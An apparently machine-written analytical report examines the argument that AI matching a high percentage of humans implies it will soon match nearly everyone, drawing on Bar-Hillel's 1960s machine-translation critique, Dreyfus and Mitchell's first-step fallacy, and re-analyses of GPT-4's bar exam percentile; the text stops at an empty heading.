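# From matching most people to matching nearly everyone: an inference about AI and the objection from what is missing

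## The argument, the objection and the terms they use

In much of the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI), people see a system match or beat a high percentage of humans at something and conclude that AI will soon match nearly all humans, or that it is already their equivalent. This report calls that step the inference. The objection from critics is that every such percentage has a missing part: people the system cannot yet match, abilities it lacks, or attempts at which it fails. They say this part may be the hardest, that it can determine whether a machine does a whole job or only most of one, and that any gap at all defeats a claim of equivalence. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a version of the objection against machine translation, and Hubert Dreyfus against AI research generally, decades before the present systems existed.

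The inference has two possible conclusions. The forecast is that AI will soon match nearly everyone, and the verdict is that AI is already equivalent to a human. Waiting will show whether the forecast is right, but it won't settle the verdict, which depends largely on what "equivalent" means. A person can accept one without the other. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd rejected the verdict early in 2026 but expected AI to become much better.

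### How proponents put it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several well-known versions of the forecast. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026–2027. He was less sure of the date in spoken remarks that month, which Windows Central quoted. He said AI would first be better than almost all humans at almost everything, and eventually better than all humans at everything, "even robotics".

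A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also gave his reasoning. Three years earlier, he wrote, AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code; now some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to it. He attributed this progress to what researchers call scaling laws. As developers add computing power and training, performance rises predictably on "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". From this he extrapolated that "if the exponential continues", AI will surpass people at practically every task within a few years at most. He said explicitly that the exponential is not certain to continue, though he thought a decade of results supported the view that it would.

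Retellings tend to drop that "if". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) printed the whole conditional sentence, but Semafor reported a flat prediction that, judging by current improvements, AI would soon be better than humans at essentially everything. In June, Amodei (2026) kept the condition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that one or two more years of the scaling laws would probably bring "powerful AI". By this he means, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks, which is a good deal more than outperforming almost all humans.

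### The inference, premise by premise

Premise 1: On some measure, an AI system matches or beats a high percentage of humans.

Premise 2: A few years ago the percentage was far lower, and it has climbed steadily since.

Premise 3: The climb will go on at a similar pace through the missing part.

Premise 4: The measure is a fair stand-in for human ability as a whole.

Forecast: AI will soon match or beat nearly everyone at nearly everything.

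The verdict needs no trend. It rests on the present score (premise 1) and the fairness of the measure (premise 4), together with a claim about what equivalence takes:

Premise 5: A system that matches that many humans on a fair measure of human ability is equivalent to a human.

Verdict: AI is already equivalent to humans.

In his 2026 essay, Amodei argues only for the forecast, and he starts from rising levels of skill instead of an exact percentage. His case is brief because most of the essay is about the risks of powerful AI and how to address them. The case rests mainly on past improvement and the reasons to expect more. He gives much less attention to the assumption that the measure is a fair stand-in, although he relies on it to go from evidence about every skill "we are able to measure" to a conclusion about essentially everything. If the skills that nobody can yet measure well improve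 more slowly, the conclusion could be wrong even if all the evidence is right.

### What a percentage can count

Many of the percentages in this debate come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers score AI systems, and the raw score is usually the share of items a system gets right. That score doesn't show how the system compares with people, so to make the comparison, researchers give the same items to a sample of people, whose score is the human baseline. The sample represents a wider group, called the reference population. A percentile is the percentage of that group who score below a given result, so a system at the 90th percentile outscores 90 of every 100 people in the group.

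The result depends greatly on which people the AI is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI. Few comparisons come close to that. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI researchers often use people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, so "human-level" claims vary with both the benchmark and the sample.

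A further difficulty remains even with a perfect sample. Suppose 100 people have 100 different trades, and each is the best of the group at their own. A system that came second in every trade would beat 99 of the 100 people at each one, but each person would still beat it at their own. Todd remarks that employers mostly hire specialists, not people picked at random.

So far the percentage has counted people. It can also count abilities or attempts, and the missing part is then something else entirely. Take 95 per cent each time:

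- People: a chess program beats 95 of a club's 100 members. The missing part is the five strongest players.
- Abilities: a system reaches the ordinary adult level on 19 of 20 listed abilities. The missing part is one whole ability, perhaps remembering what happened last week.
- Attempts: a system books the right train on 95 of 100 tries. The missing part is five passengers with the wrong ticket.

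An argument can switch from one kind of percentage to another without anyone noticing. Suppose a system answers 95 of 100 exam questions correctly, which is a percentage of attempts. Somebody may repeat this as "better than 95 per cent of people", but if 60 of every 100 candidates get 96 or more right, the system beats at most 40 of every 100. Somebody else may conclude that the system has 95 per cent of human abilities, which no single exam could show. The same confusion can make a system look worse than it is, since a system that solves only half of a set of very hard problems may still do better than almost everyone.

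A real example comes from a late 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Amodei noted that the best result on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software engineering tasks, had risen from 3 or 4 per cent to about 50 per cent in ten months. He guessed that it would reach 90 per cent within another year, mentioned similar gains in graduate-level science, and said that a straight extrapolation would put models "above the highest professional level" within a few years. The SWE-bench figures measure the share of tasks solved, while the conclusion ranks AI against people. Linking the two requires a human baseline, the scores of professional engineers on the same tasks, which the passage doesn't give. The conclusion may well be true, but the percentages alone don't establish it. Amodei allows that listeners can "quibble with what tasks and for what", and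 in the 2025 essay he calls the numbers on the scaling curve "a crude average".

His best-known phrase, about almost all humans at almost all things, refers to a proportion of people and a proportion of abilities, but it doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed.

### Uneven abilities and the term AGI

These distinctions matter more because AI improves unevenly. Researchers describe its abilities as jagged, meaning very high in some areas and very low in others. Todd's examples from early 2026 were systems that knew more languages than any human but were worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to redecorate a bathroom.

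One response is to report a cognitive profile, a list of results ability by ability, instead of a single number. Any single number requires deciding how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and say that matching "almost anyone" would require reaching the 99th percentile on all ten. Even then, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of what humans can do. They think a system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle in at least some real-world settings.

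Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper and Shane Legg coined it again, independently, in 2001. There is still no agreed threshold. Todd sets four definitions side by side:

- Google DeepMind: the level of the median skilled human on a wide range of non-physical tasks.
- Yoshua Bengio and co-authors: human-level results on ten key cognitive capabilities.
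- Geoffrey Hinton: at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive things they do.
- OpenAI: better than humans at most economically valuable work.

A high percentage could satisfy one of these definitions and fall well short of another, so "AI has reached AGI" has little clear meaning until the speaker picks one. None of the four, as Todd gives them, specifies how reliably the system must perform.

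### The objection, premise by premise

Premise 1: A high percentage leaves out some people, some abilities or some attempts.

Premise 2: Developers tend to solve the easier cases first, so the missing part may be harder than everything before it.

Premise 3: Some jobs fail entirely when one part fails, so a system that can't do one small part may be unable to do the job.

Premise 4: Equivalence covers the whole range of what humans do, so one lasting gap refutes it.

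Conclusion: A high percentage does not by itself establish the forecast or the verdict.

This conclusion is modest. Critics often want a stronger one, that AI will not match nearly everyone soon, and for that they need evidence that the missing part is harder, not only that it may be. Gary Marcus, who writes books on natural and artificial intelligence, has made both kinds of argument. In *AI Geopolitics debate!*, a reply to Amodei's January 2025 essay, Marcus objected to the lack of evidence, calling 2026–2027 "made up dates". Marcus also offered Amodei a $100,000 bet that AI smarter than almost all humans would not exist by the end of 2027. The bet, which has a year still to run, is itself a forecast and needs support just as Amodei's does.

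The premise about equivalence also looks too strong, and critics have to say which gaps in ability matter. Every person lacks some abilities that other people have, so if any single gap ruled out equivalence, no individual human would count as equivalent to humans.

The objection also does not depend on AI being weak. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at major AI companies and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In January, Amodei said that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and AI has since solved some of the most famous ones. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI.

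Missing parts can also shrink quickly. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasted Amodei's forecast with findings that AI still failed at more than 95 per cent of remote freelance projects. But it also cited evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that language models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in a few years. This may not hold across the whole economy, but where it does, a high failure rate today is a poor guide to how long the failures will last.

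Single examples of AI failure can go out of date quickly, as two did in the forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*. Its author had asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and received 401, but a commenter then gave the task to a newer model, OpenAI's o3, which got it right. The author also had to correct a claim that Gemini could not beat a Pokémon game, because it already had. The post's main argument does not depend on either example. It is that a single line from less to more intelligent is a poor way to compare humans with AI, because no human is expert at one task and useless at a closely related one. Another commenter accepted that AI's abilities are uneven but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case the single line would work well enough.

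### How strong the inference is

The forecast that AI will match nearly everyone does not follow deductively from the high percentage of people it already matches and the past rise in that percentage. A runner may go from beating 10 per cent of a marathon field to beating 90 per cent in three years and never come close to winning. Amodei accepted in the 2024 interview that "nothing but inductive inference" showed that the next two years would resemble the last ten. His confidence came largely from having watched earlier objections fail, such as the claim that AI could make sense for a sentence but not for a paragraph.

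The useful question, then, is how much a high percentage should raise anyone's confidence. Suppose there are three possibilities, each with a probability of one third: AI stalls after passing 50 per cent of people, it stalls at 97 per cent, or it does not stall before nearly everyone. Now AI reaches 95 per cent. The early stall is ruled out, and the other two both predicted this result, so

P(no stall | 95 per cent reached) = (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2.

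The result raises confidence in the forecast from a third to a half, but it does not help distinguish "no stall" from "stall at 97", since AI would pass 95 per cent either way. The speed of progress might distinguish them, if a system nearing a ceiling usually slows down first. If so, the acceleration Amodei reported in September favours the forecast, but only for the abilities whose progress someone is tracking.

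## Taking early success for most of the way: machine translation and the first-step fallacy

Machine translation researchers had this argument in the 1950s. Progress was fast and many of them expected a working system soon, but one of the field's founders told them they had mistaken the easy part for most of the job.

The founder was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician. He organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952, when, by his own account, he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on it. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and spent about three million dollars a year. That autumn he toured nearly all the main American research centres and reported on them in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960).

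### Many problems solved, but the simplest ones

Early programs for translating Russian were often little more than a dictionary, yet an expert reader could usually make sense of the output with some effort. Bar-Hillel understood why this persuaded people that a finished system was near. But he wrote that the problems solved so far were "indeed many but just the simplest ones", while the "few" that remained were "very hard indeed". He was judging progress against fully automatic, high quality translation, which meant matching an experienced human translator without human help.

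In an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he showed how counting can mislead. Take a Russian sentence of twenty words. If seven or eight of them have only one English rendering and the rest have several, the possible English versions run to a few tens of thousands. Now suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each. The number of versions left is

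3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

If there were 30,000 to begin with, the program has eliminated 99.7 per cent of them, which makes the task look nearly finished. But four of the original twelve or thirteen ambiguous words remain, and no available method could settle them. Bar-Hillel thought even this was optimistic. He estimated that nobody could yet get the number of ambiguous words in such a sentence below five or six.

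Bar-Hillel called this mistake the "80% fallacy", a name he took from an earlier paper by Bull, Africa and Teichroew. The fallacy is to expect the last 20 per cent to take a quarter of the effort of the first 80. Bar-Hillel expected it to take "many, many times this effort", and he expected a few per cent to stay out of reach for ever. His prediction about effort turned out very differently from his prediction about what was possible.

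### A smooth translation that is 5 per cent wrong

Some research groups accepted that they could not match a human translator and proposed to settle for "95%", a trade slogan that Bar-Hillel warned against taking literally. The machine would print a complete and fluent text, using the most common translation wherever it couldn't decide. Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous because readers of a fluent text with one wrong sentence in twenty can't tell which sentence is wrong, while a clumsy translation at least puts them on guard. He called such output low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise", and feared that people would act on the mistakes.

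His example was a Russian word that has one meaning in almost every chemistry paper. A program with a chemistry glossary will nearly always translate it correctly. When the word means something else, the program will produce a sentence that makes sense but is false. Even a post-editor, a person who corrects machine output, may have no chance of noticing the error, especially since people are less likely to expect an exception to a more dependable rule.

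He wanted the machine instead to mark doubtful sentences by offering the post-editor several renderings to choose from. Where it gave only one grammatical rendering, that rendering should be about as safe as the average qualified translator's. This is a good point because it doesn't depend on the exact percentage. If a program marks the 50 doubtful sentences in a text of 1,000, a person has to check only those 50, but if it gets the same 50 wrong without marking them, the person has to check all 1,000.

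Two years later, in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he also calculated how much time bad output could take from readers. If a machine saves a translator two hours on a page, but each of 100 scientists then needs twelve minutes to read it instead of six, the readers lose ten hours in total.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel based his case that the last few per cent were impossible on one sentence, "The box was in the pen." In the surrounding story, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and is happy to have found it. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or a small enclosure where children play. Anyone who knows English well takes it to mean a playpen here, usually without noticing the other meaning. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

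Grammar does not help, since "pen" is a noun in both senses and either fits equally well. Bar-Hillel argued that the neighbouring words do not help either. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had done much to start the field, had suggested that anyone who looked at enough words on either side could work out the meaning of the one in the middle. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. A program that only associates words with their neighbours will choose the right meaning in "The pen was in the inkstand", because inkstands go with writing, but it will wrongly choose the same meaning in "The inkstand was in the pen".

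Human readers can tell which meaning of "pen" is intended because they know how big things are. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a fountain pen. The machine would therefore need facts about the world as well as about language.

When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they first asked why the machine could not be given the facts. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because people know endlessly many facts. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People don't keep all of these facts in memory but infer them when needed. He granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had a serious scheme for getting it to make them when an intelligent person would.

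This is the weak point of the argument. The chairs show that nobody could write down every fact in advance, so a translating machine would have to infer some of them. They don't show that a machine can't make such inferences, and Bar-Hillel doesn't say they do. Nobody had a good proposal in 1960, which is a reason to expect a long wait but doesn't support the claim that "no imaginable program" could do it. In much of the appendix he spoke only of the foreseeable future, a far easier claim to defend. In the main survey, however, he described the argument as nearly a full demonstration that the goal was unattainable "altogether".

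The second gap concerns how often such sentences come up. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea, and that a whole article might contain none. He thought this didn't matter, because as long as they come up sometimes, anyone who promises human quality needs a human to check the output. But his standard was the average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and he said he was comparing only averages. If pen sentences are rarer than a translator's ordinary slips, a machine could get every one of them wrong and still match the translator on average.

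### How the prediction fared

For a long time events favoured him. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who became the best-known critic of early AI, reviewed the results in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Five American government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation in ten years, and in 1966 an official report found "no immediate or predictable prospect" of anything useful.

Half a century later, the difficulty was still there. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, proposed testing translation programs on pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two and contain a pronoun that can be interpreted only with knowledge of the world. In "The book doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the book, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. In French, the pronoun has to be masculine for the book and feminine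 for the suitcase, so the program has to choose between them.

Current language models handle sentences like these, including the one about the pen. Developers trained the models on enormous amounts of text, so nobody had to compile the universal encyclopedia by hand. Along with grammar, the models acquired a great deal of ordinary knowledge and some ability to combine facts when a sentence requires it. In 1962 Bar-Hillel dismissed the idea of using learning machines for translation as "premature" at best, which was fair given the machines of the time. But in the same essay he predicted that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

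The best evidence on that prediction comes from the annual Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT. Competing systems and human translators translate the same new texts, and human judges score the translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The organisers had deliberately chosen harder texts than in earlier years.

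The change was recent. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined the most detailed of these human evaluations. In 2022 and 2023 the human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it came first in none of three, and for English to Spanish it was eighth of 15. Judges had marked at least one error in between 19 and 87 per cent of the human translations' segments (short stretches of text), depending on the language pair. Each human translation is one commissioned piece of work, and quality varies with the translator, so a system that beats it has not necessarily beaten the best translators. But Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator, and by that standard "never" was wrong for a good many languages.

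The parts of translation that machines still do badly are not quite the ones he expected. He declined to discuss literary translation, saying he wasn't qualified. In the 2025 tests literary texts were the easiest, although the English one was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site. Kocmi and colleagues found speech the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. Even leading systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. The tests did not include scientific texts, his main concern. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), from the German university FAU, reports that in a competition on English–Turkish scientific translation, models were still well behind human experts at following expert terminology, so his worry about the chemistry glossary still applies. Whole languages are also still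 untested. The 2026 round, which Kocmi (2026) announced in March in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, added Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, which have few speakers.

His warning about smooth mistakes has held up better than his prediction. Researchers often grade machine translations with scoring programs, most of which compare the machine's version with a human one. Kim and colleagues tested such programs by damaging the human version in controlled ways, for example by replacing the painter Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso, and checking whether the score fell as it should. When a name was swapped, one widely used older program scored the comparison with the damaged version higher 98 per cent of the time, and the best program did so 23 per cent of the time. Across all kinds of damage, native speakers who saw the original text and both versions side by side preferred the undamaged one in 99.8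 per cent of cases and called the rest ties. Ordinary readers of a translation have only one version and usually can't read the original.

Even experts do less well when the errors have not been planted. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports low agreement among human annotators who marked errors in translations, and agreement varied widely by language and subject. On some tasks, language models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. So a claim that a translation is "95 per cent correct" depends a good deal on who marked the errors.

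Bar-Hillel was right that the remaining problems would be much harder. The first burst of progress took less than ten years, and the rest took about sixty. It is hard to say whether the rest also took many times the effort, because much of the work that closed the gap went into general language models, and good translation was one of the results. Nobody could have predicted the date of good machine translation by extrapolating the progress of translation programs.

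### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel came to see translation as one case of a general mistake, which was to take early success for most of the way. He was already objecting to this in the late 1950s, when the AI pioneer John McCarthy described a planned program with common sense. In McCarthy's example, the program works out that a person at a desk who wants to get to the airport should start by walking to the car. In the printed *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that mattered, and whether a taxi might be cheaper. He said McCarthy had perhaps "paved the way for the first step", but that it was "a gross exaggeration" to claim to be well on the way.

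McCarthy replied that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the small example, and that solving them there would make it easy to move on to more complicated ones. Much of the later argument depends on whether this is true. Solving a small problem is real progress towards a large one if both have the same difficulties, but it is little evidence of progress if the main difficulty appears only at full size.

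The name came later, in 1972, when Dreyfus credited Bar-Hillel with identifying the "fallacy of the successful first step" and quoted a talk he had given to AI researchers. Bar-Hillel had told them that people who get a computer to do something new tend to think the rest is only a matter of technical skill. He said the step from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little is "very much smaller than the next step", which is doing it well.

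Bar-Hillel's favourite illustration came from chess, where a computer that plays the first six or seven moves well may not be able to play the rest of the game. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he was about to use this example at a conference in 1967 when Seymour Papert of MIT told the audience about a new program that played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel publicly admitted that he seemed to have been wrong. Then he went to MIT and played the program. It followed the standard openings perfectly, answering within a second or so. On the tenth move he deliberately played something experts would not recommend, and the program took a minute and a half to reply with a terrible blunder.

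So he had been right after all, for about thirty years. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion.

Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel "too generous" for assuming that the early steps led in the right direction and warning only that the later ones were longer. Dreyfus objected that nobody had shown that the direction was right. Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement towards the final goal, and by that definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. In a later version his brother Stuart, an engineer, made the man a monkey. Reaching the moon requires a completely different technique from climbing.

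One of Dreyfus's better examples is STUDENT, a program from the 1960s that solved algebra problems written in English. Its creator, Daniel Bobrow, acknowledged that it accepted only a restricted part of the language, but he also called it a first step towards communicating with computers in ordinary English. STUDENT looked for words such as "times" and "equals" and turned the rest of the sentence into variables, so it read "the number of times I went to the movies" as a multiplication. Improving the program on algebra problems would not have brought it much closer to understanding that phrase.

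Dreyfus was wrong about some other things. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, and robots have since played it. But Dreyfus seems to have been largely right about the programs he examined in detail. Today's language models came from neural networks, which learn from examples, rather than from adding more rules to programs like STUDENT. In a note to the 1972 book, he wrote that the possibility of a large enough neural net learning was "not excluded", although in the main text he dismissed the existing work on such networks as having produced nothing interesting.

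The monkey analogy is an objection only to a method, and people did reach the moon by other means. Likewise, a forecast that AI will match nearly everyone could still be right if today's methods failed, unless the forecast depends on those methods.

### Mitchell's version

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell updated the charge. The first of the four fallacies she blamed for overconfidence about AI was the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell thought the supposed continuum left out the obstacle of common sense.

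Mitchell supported this with the field's history of swings between high hopes and disappointment, and with evidence that systems often learn shortcuts. A program can get the right answers by exploiting statistical patterns in a test, without having the skill the test is named after. She concluded that systems that outscored people on reading tests were still far from matching human reading in general.

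Part of the paper soon became outdated. Mitchell listed conversational companions, along with self-driving cars and housekeeping robots, among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected. Less than two years later, chatbots were holding long conversations with millions of people. She counted translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines, although in 1960 translation had been the standard example of something they could not do.

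### When early success is weak evidence

Calling something a fallacy suggests that early success proves nothing, but usually it proves something. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier example of a stall at 97 per cent, here written as odds:

odds after the success = odds before × P(success if the method can go all the way) ÷ P(success if it cannot).

For example, the chess program had the standard openings in memory, so it would have played the first nine moves well whether or not it could play the rest of the game. The two probabilities are about equal, so their ratio is about 1 and an observer could learn almost nothing from nine good moves. The tenth move was a much better test. Suppose that a program able to play the whole game would find a sensible reply 90 per cent of the time, and one that relied on memorised openings 30 per cent. A sensible reply would then have tripled the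 odds that the program could play the whole game. The program blundered instead, which had probabilities of 10 and 70 per cent, so the odds were divided by seven.

The same thing can happen to a benchmark score. Suppose a test has 1,000 sentences, of which 950 need only a dictionary and grammar and 50 need knowledge of the world, like the one about the pen. A program with no such knowledge could rise from 50 per cent to 95 per cent over the years by improving only on the first kind. Its rising score would then be no evidence about the other 50 sentences. Scoring those 50 separately solves the problem. Bar-Hillel offered a similar test in 1960, when he promised to find printed Russian sentences that would defeat any translation program his colleagues proposed. Davis's sentence pairs serve the same purpose.

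Early success is therefore weakest as evidence of further progress when developers have solved the easy cases first, or when the method relies on a trick that stops working outside the test. It is also weak when the task needs fewer abilities than people assumed. A history quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, says early researchers were convinced that they could isolate the principles of all intelligent behaviour in chess and then apply them elsewhere. Chess turned out to need few of the abilities people use in the rest of life.

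Success is much stronger evidence when it includes the cases that critics said in advance would be hard. Pen sentences were such a case, and programs now get them right. Anyone who thought in 1960 that world knowledge was the barrier should by now have changed their mind a good deal about what machines can do, both in translation and more generally.

### The reply that language models are already partly general

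The most direct answer to Mitchell is that a language model is more general than a chess computer. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a model that translates can also answer questions, summarise a contract and write computer code without being rebuilt for each task. An online *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* (2021) made this reply when GPT-3 was the leading example. The reviewer accepted that the first-step fallacy is real but called GPT-3 "kinda general". The reviewer also said that even narrow successes carry over a little, because the techniques that worked for chess helped with other games and problems in which a program searches through possible moves.

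The reviewer also offered some admittedly rough numbers. If chess is 0.001 per cent of general intelligence and GPT-3 is 1 per cent, then GPT-3 is closer to 100 per cent than to chess, because it is already a thousand times ahead of chess and needs to grow only a hundredfold. But this holds only if every tenfold increase is about equally difficult, which Bar-Hillel denied. On the same scale, going from 90 to 100 per cent is less than a twentieth of the distance from 10 to 100, so the missing part looks small before anyone knows what it contains.

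The reply is stronger without the numbers. When one system improves at many different tasks at once, it is less likely that a separate trick explains each improvement, and the system is more likely to progress at tasks nobody has tested. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus did not have this evidence, and there is far more of it now than when Mitchell wrote. But it is strongest for tasks that resemble the ones already tested. Translation, coding and exam questions all come to the model as text and are usually finished fairly quickly, so success at all three is weaker evidence that a model could manage a building project for six months.

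When many tasks depend on the same missing ability, they are likely to improve together once AI acquires it. A lack of world knowledge held back translation, conversation and question answering for decades, and all three improved within a few years once models had enough of it. If the lack of a single ability, such as learning on the job over several weeks, now keeps AI from doing many kinds of work, those gaps may also persist until AI gains the ability and then close at about the same time. Until then, rising scores on tasks that don't need the ability would be weak evidence of whether the gaps were about to close.

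## From a test score to a rank among people

To find out how many people an AI system has overtaken on a test, someone has to give people the same test and count how many score lower. A rising score alone doesn't show this. The resulting percentile can mislead if those people were an unusual group, if they worked under different conditions from the system, or if the test measures something narrower than its name suggests. All three problems affected one of the best-known comparisons between AI and people.

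### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, with a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers. Journalists and legal scholars quickly repeated the figure. Martínez (2024) tried to find out where it came from in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*.

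The exam has a maximum of 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays, and GPT-4 scored about 298. The exam's publisher doesn't release percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its own. But in a footnote to a draft, the researchers who ran the simulation had mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Martínez looked at old charts from Illinois. A score of 300 was at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart but at the 70th in July figures.

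Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they are easier to beat. February scores are still lower. NCBE (2026), the national body that writes the exam, reported an average multiple-choice score of 131.2 for February 2026 and 140.7 for July.

Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile against several groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
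|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Nobody publishes the full spread of scores for first-time candidates, so Martínez assumed a bell curve, took its average from official data and worked out its width from the pass rate in New York. The last row then follows from the one above it. Of every 100 first-time candidates, GPT-4 outscores about 62. About 31 of the 100 score below 270, the most common pass mark. Leaving them out, 69 people remain, and GPT-4 outscores 62 − 31 = 31 of them:

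31 ÷ 69 = 45 per cent.

(Martínez's abstract gives 48 per cent, but the table and the main text give 45.)

GPT-4's score is the same in every row, and which row matters depends on the claim. No percentile is needed to show that GPT-4 would pass, since 298 is above the passing score of 270. The last row shows whether it did as well on the exam as a typical new lawyer, and there it falls slightly short. "Better than nine in ten candidates" is true only of a sitting full of people who had failed before. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the simulation rejected Martínez's conclusion.

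The essay percentiles are less reliable than the rest. Official graders follow a detailed marking guide and practise on sample essays until their marks agree. The researchers who graded GPT-4's essays were lawyers, but they had no such guide. They compared the essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, and nobody knows what marks those answers received. GPT-4's true essay score could therefore be higher or lower than the one Martínez started from.

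Extrapolating from percentiles can make forecasts of AI progress too high or too low. Among first-time candidates, GPT-3.5, the previous model, was at about the 2nd percentile, so OpenAI's models rose 60 percentile points in one generation. But people bunch together in the middle of a bell curve, so each extra point on the test overtakes more of them there. By Martínez's estimates, going from 280 to 300 points lifts a candidate from the 41st percentile to the 64th, while going from 350 to 370 adds only three percentile points. A system that improves by the same number of points every year will therefore rise quickly through the middle ranks and then seem to stall near the top.

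### Current models on law exams

In 2023 GPT-4 reached the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight newer models on an April 2025 exam that came out after their training data ended. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, answered all 77 questions correctly. The other five large models got between 92 and 99 per cent right, and all of them now have stronger successors. Some people also get perfect scores, including the expert who reviewed Ku's training material, and the LSAT can't show whether they or the model would do better on harder questions.

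The most recent American figure for the bar exam itself comes from Descrybe, which sells a competing product and so had no reason to overstate its rivals' scores. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 multiple-choice questions. They therefore got roughly 88 to 94 per cent right, compared with about 76 per cent for GPT-4.

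Essays are still harder for AI than multiple choice, and results vary widely between models. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian law exams, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the past top scorers on all four multiple-choice exams. On the written papers, all five graders gave the human answers higher marks in practice and procedure, but three of the five preferred the AI's answers in advocacy and ethics.

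In Thailand, researchers gave bar exam essays to eight models and 42 students. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 out of 30, one point less than the second-best student. Five of the other models scored between 8 and 12, well below the pass mark of 15. It is therefore true both that AI nearly matches the best students and that most AI models fail, because the comparison also depends on which models are chosen to represent AI. For a claim about what AI can do, the best model is the right choice. The spread was even wider in *GPBam* (2026), a test of German public law on which Claude Opus 5 scored 76 out of 100 and the median of 32 models was 30. Turning that 76 into a rank among people would require law students' marks on the same cases.

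### The conditions of the test

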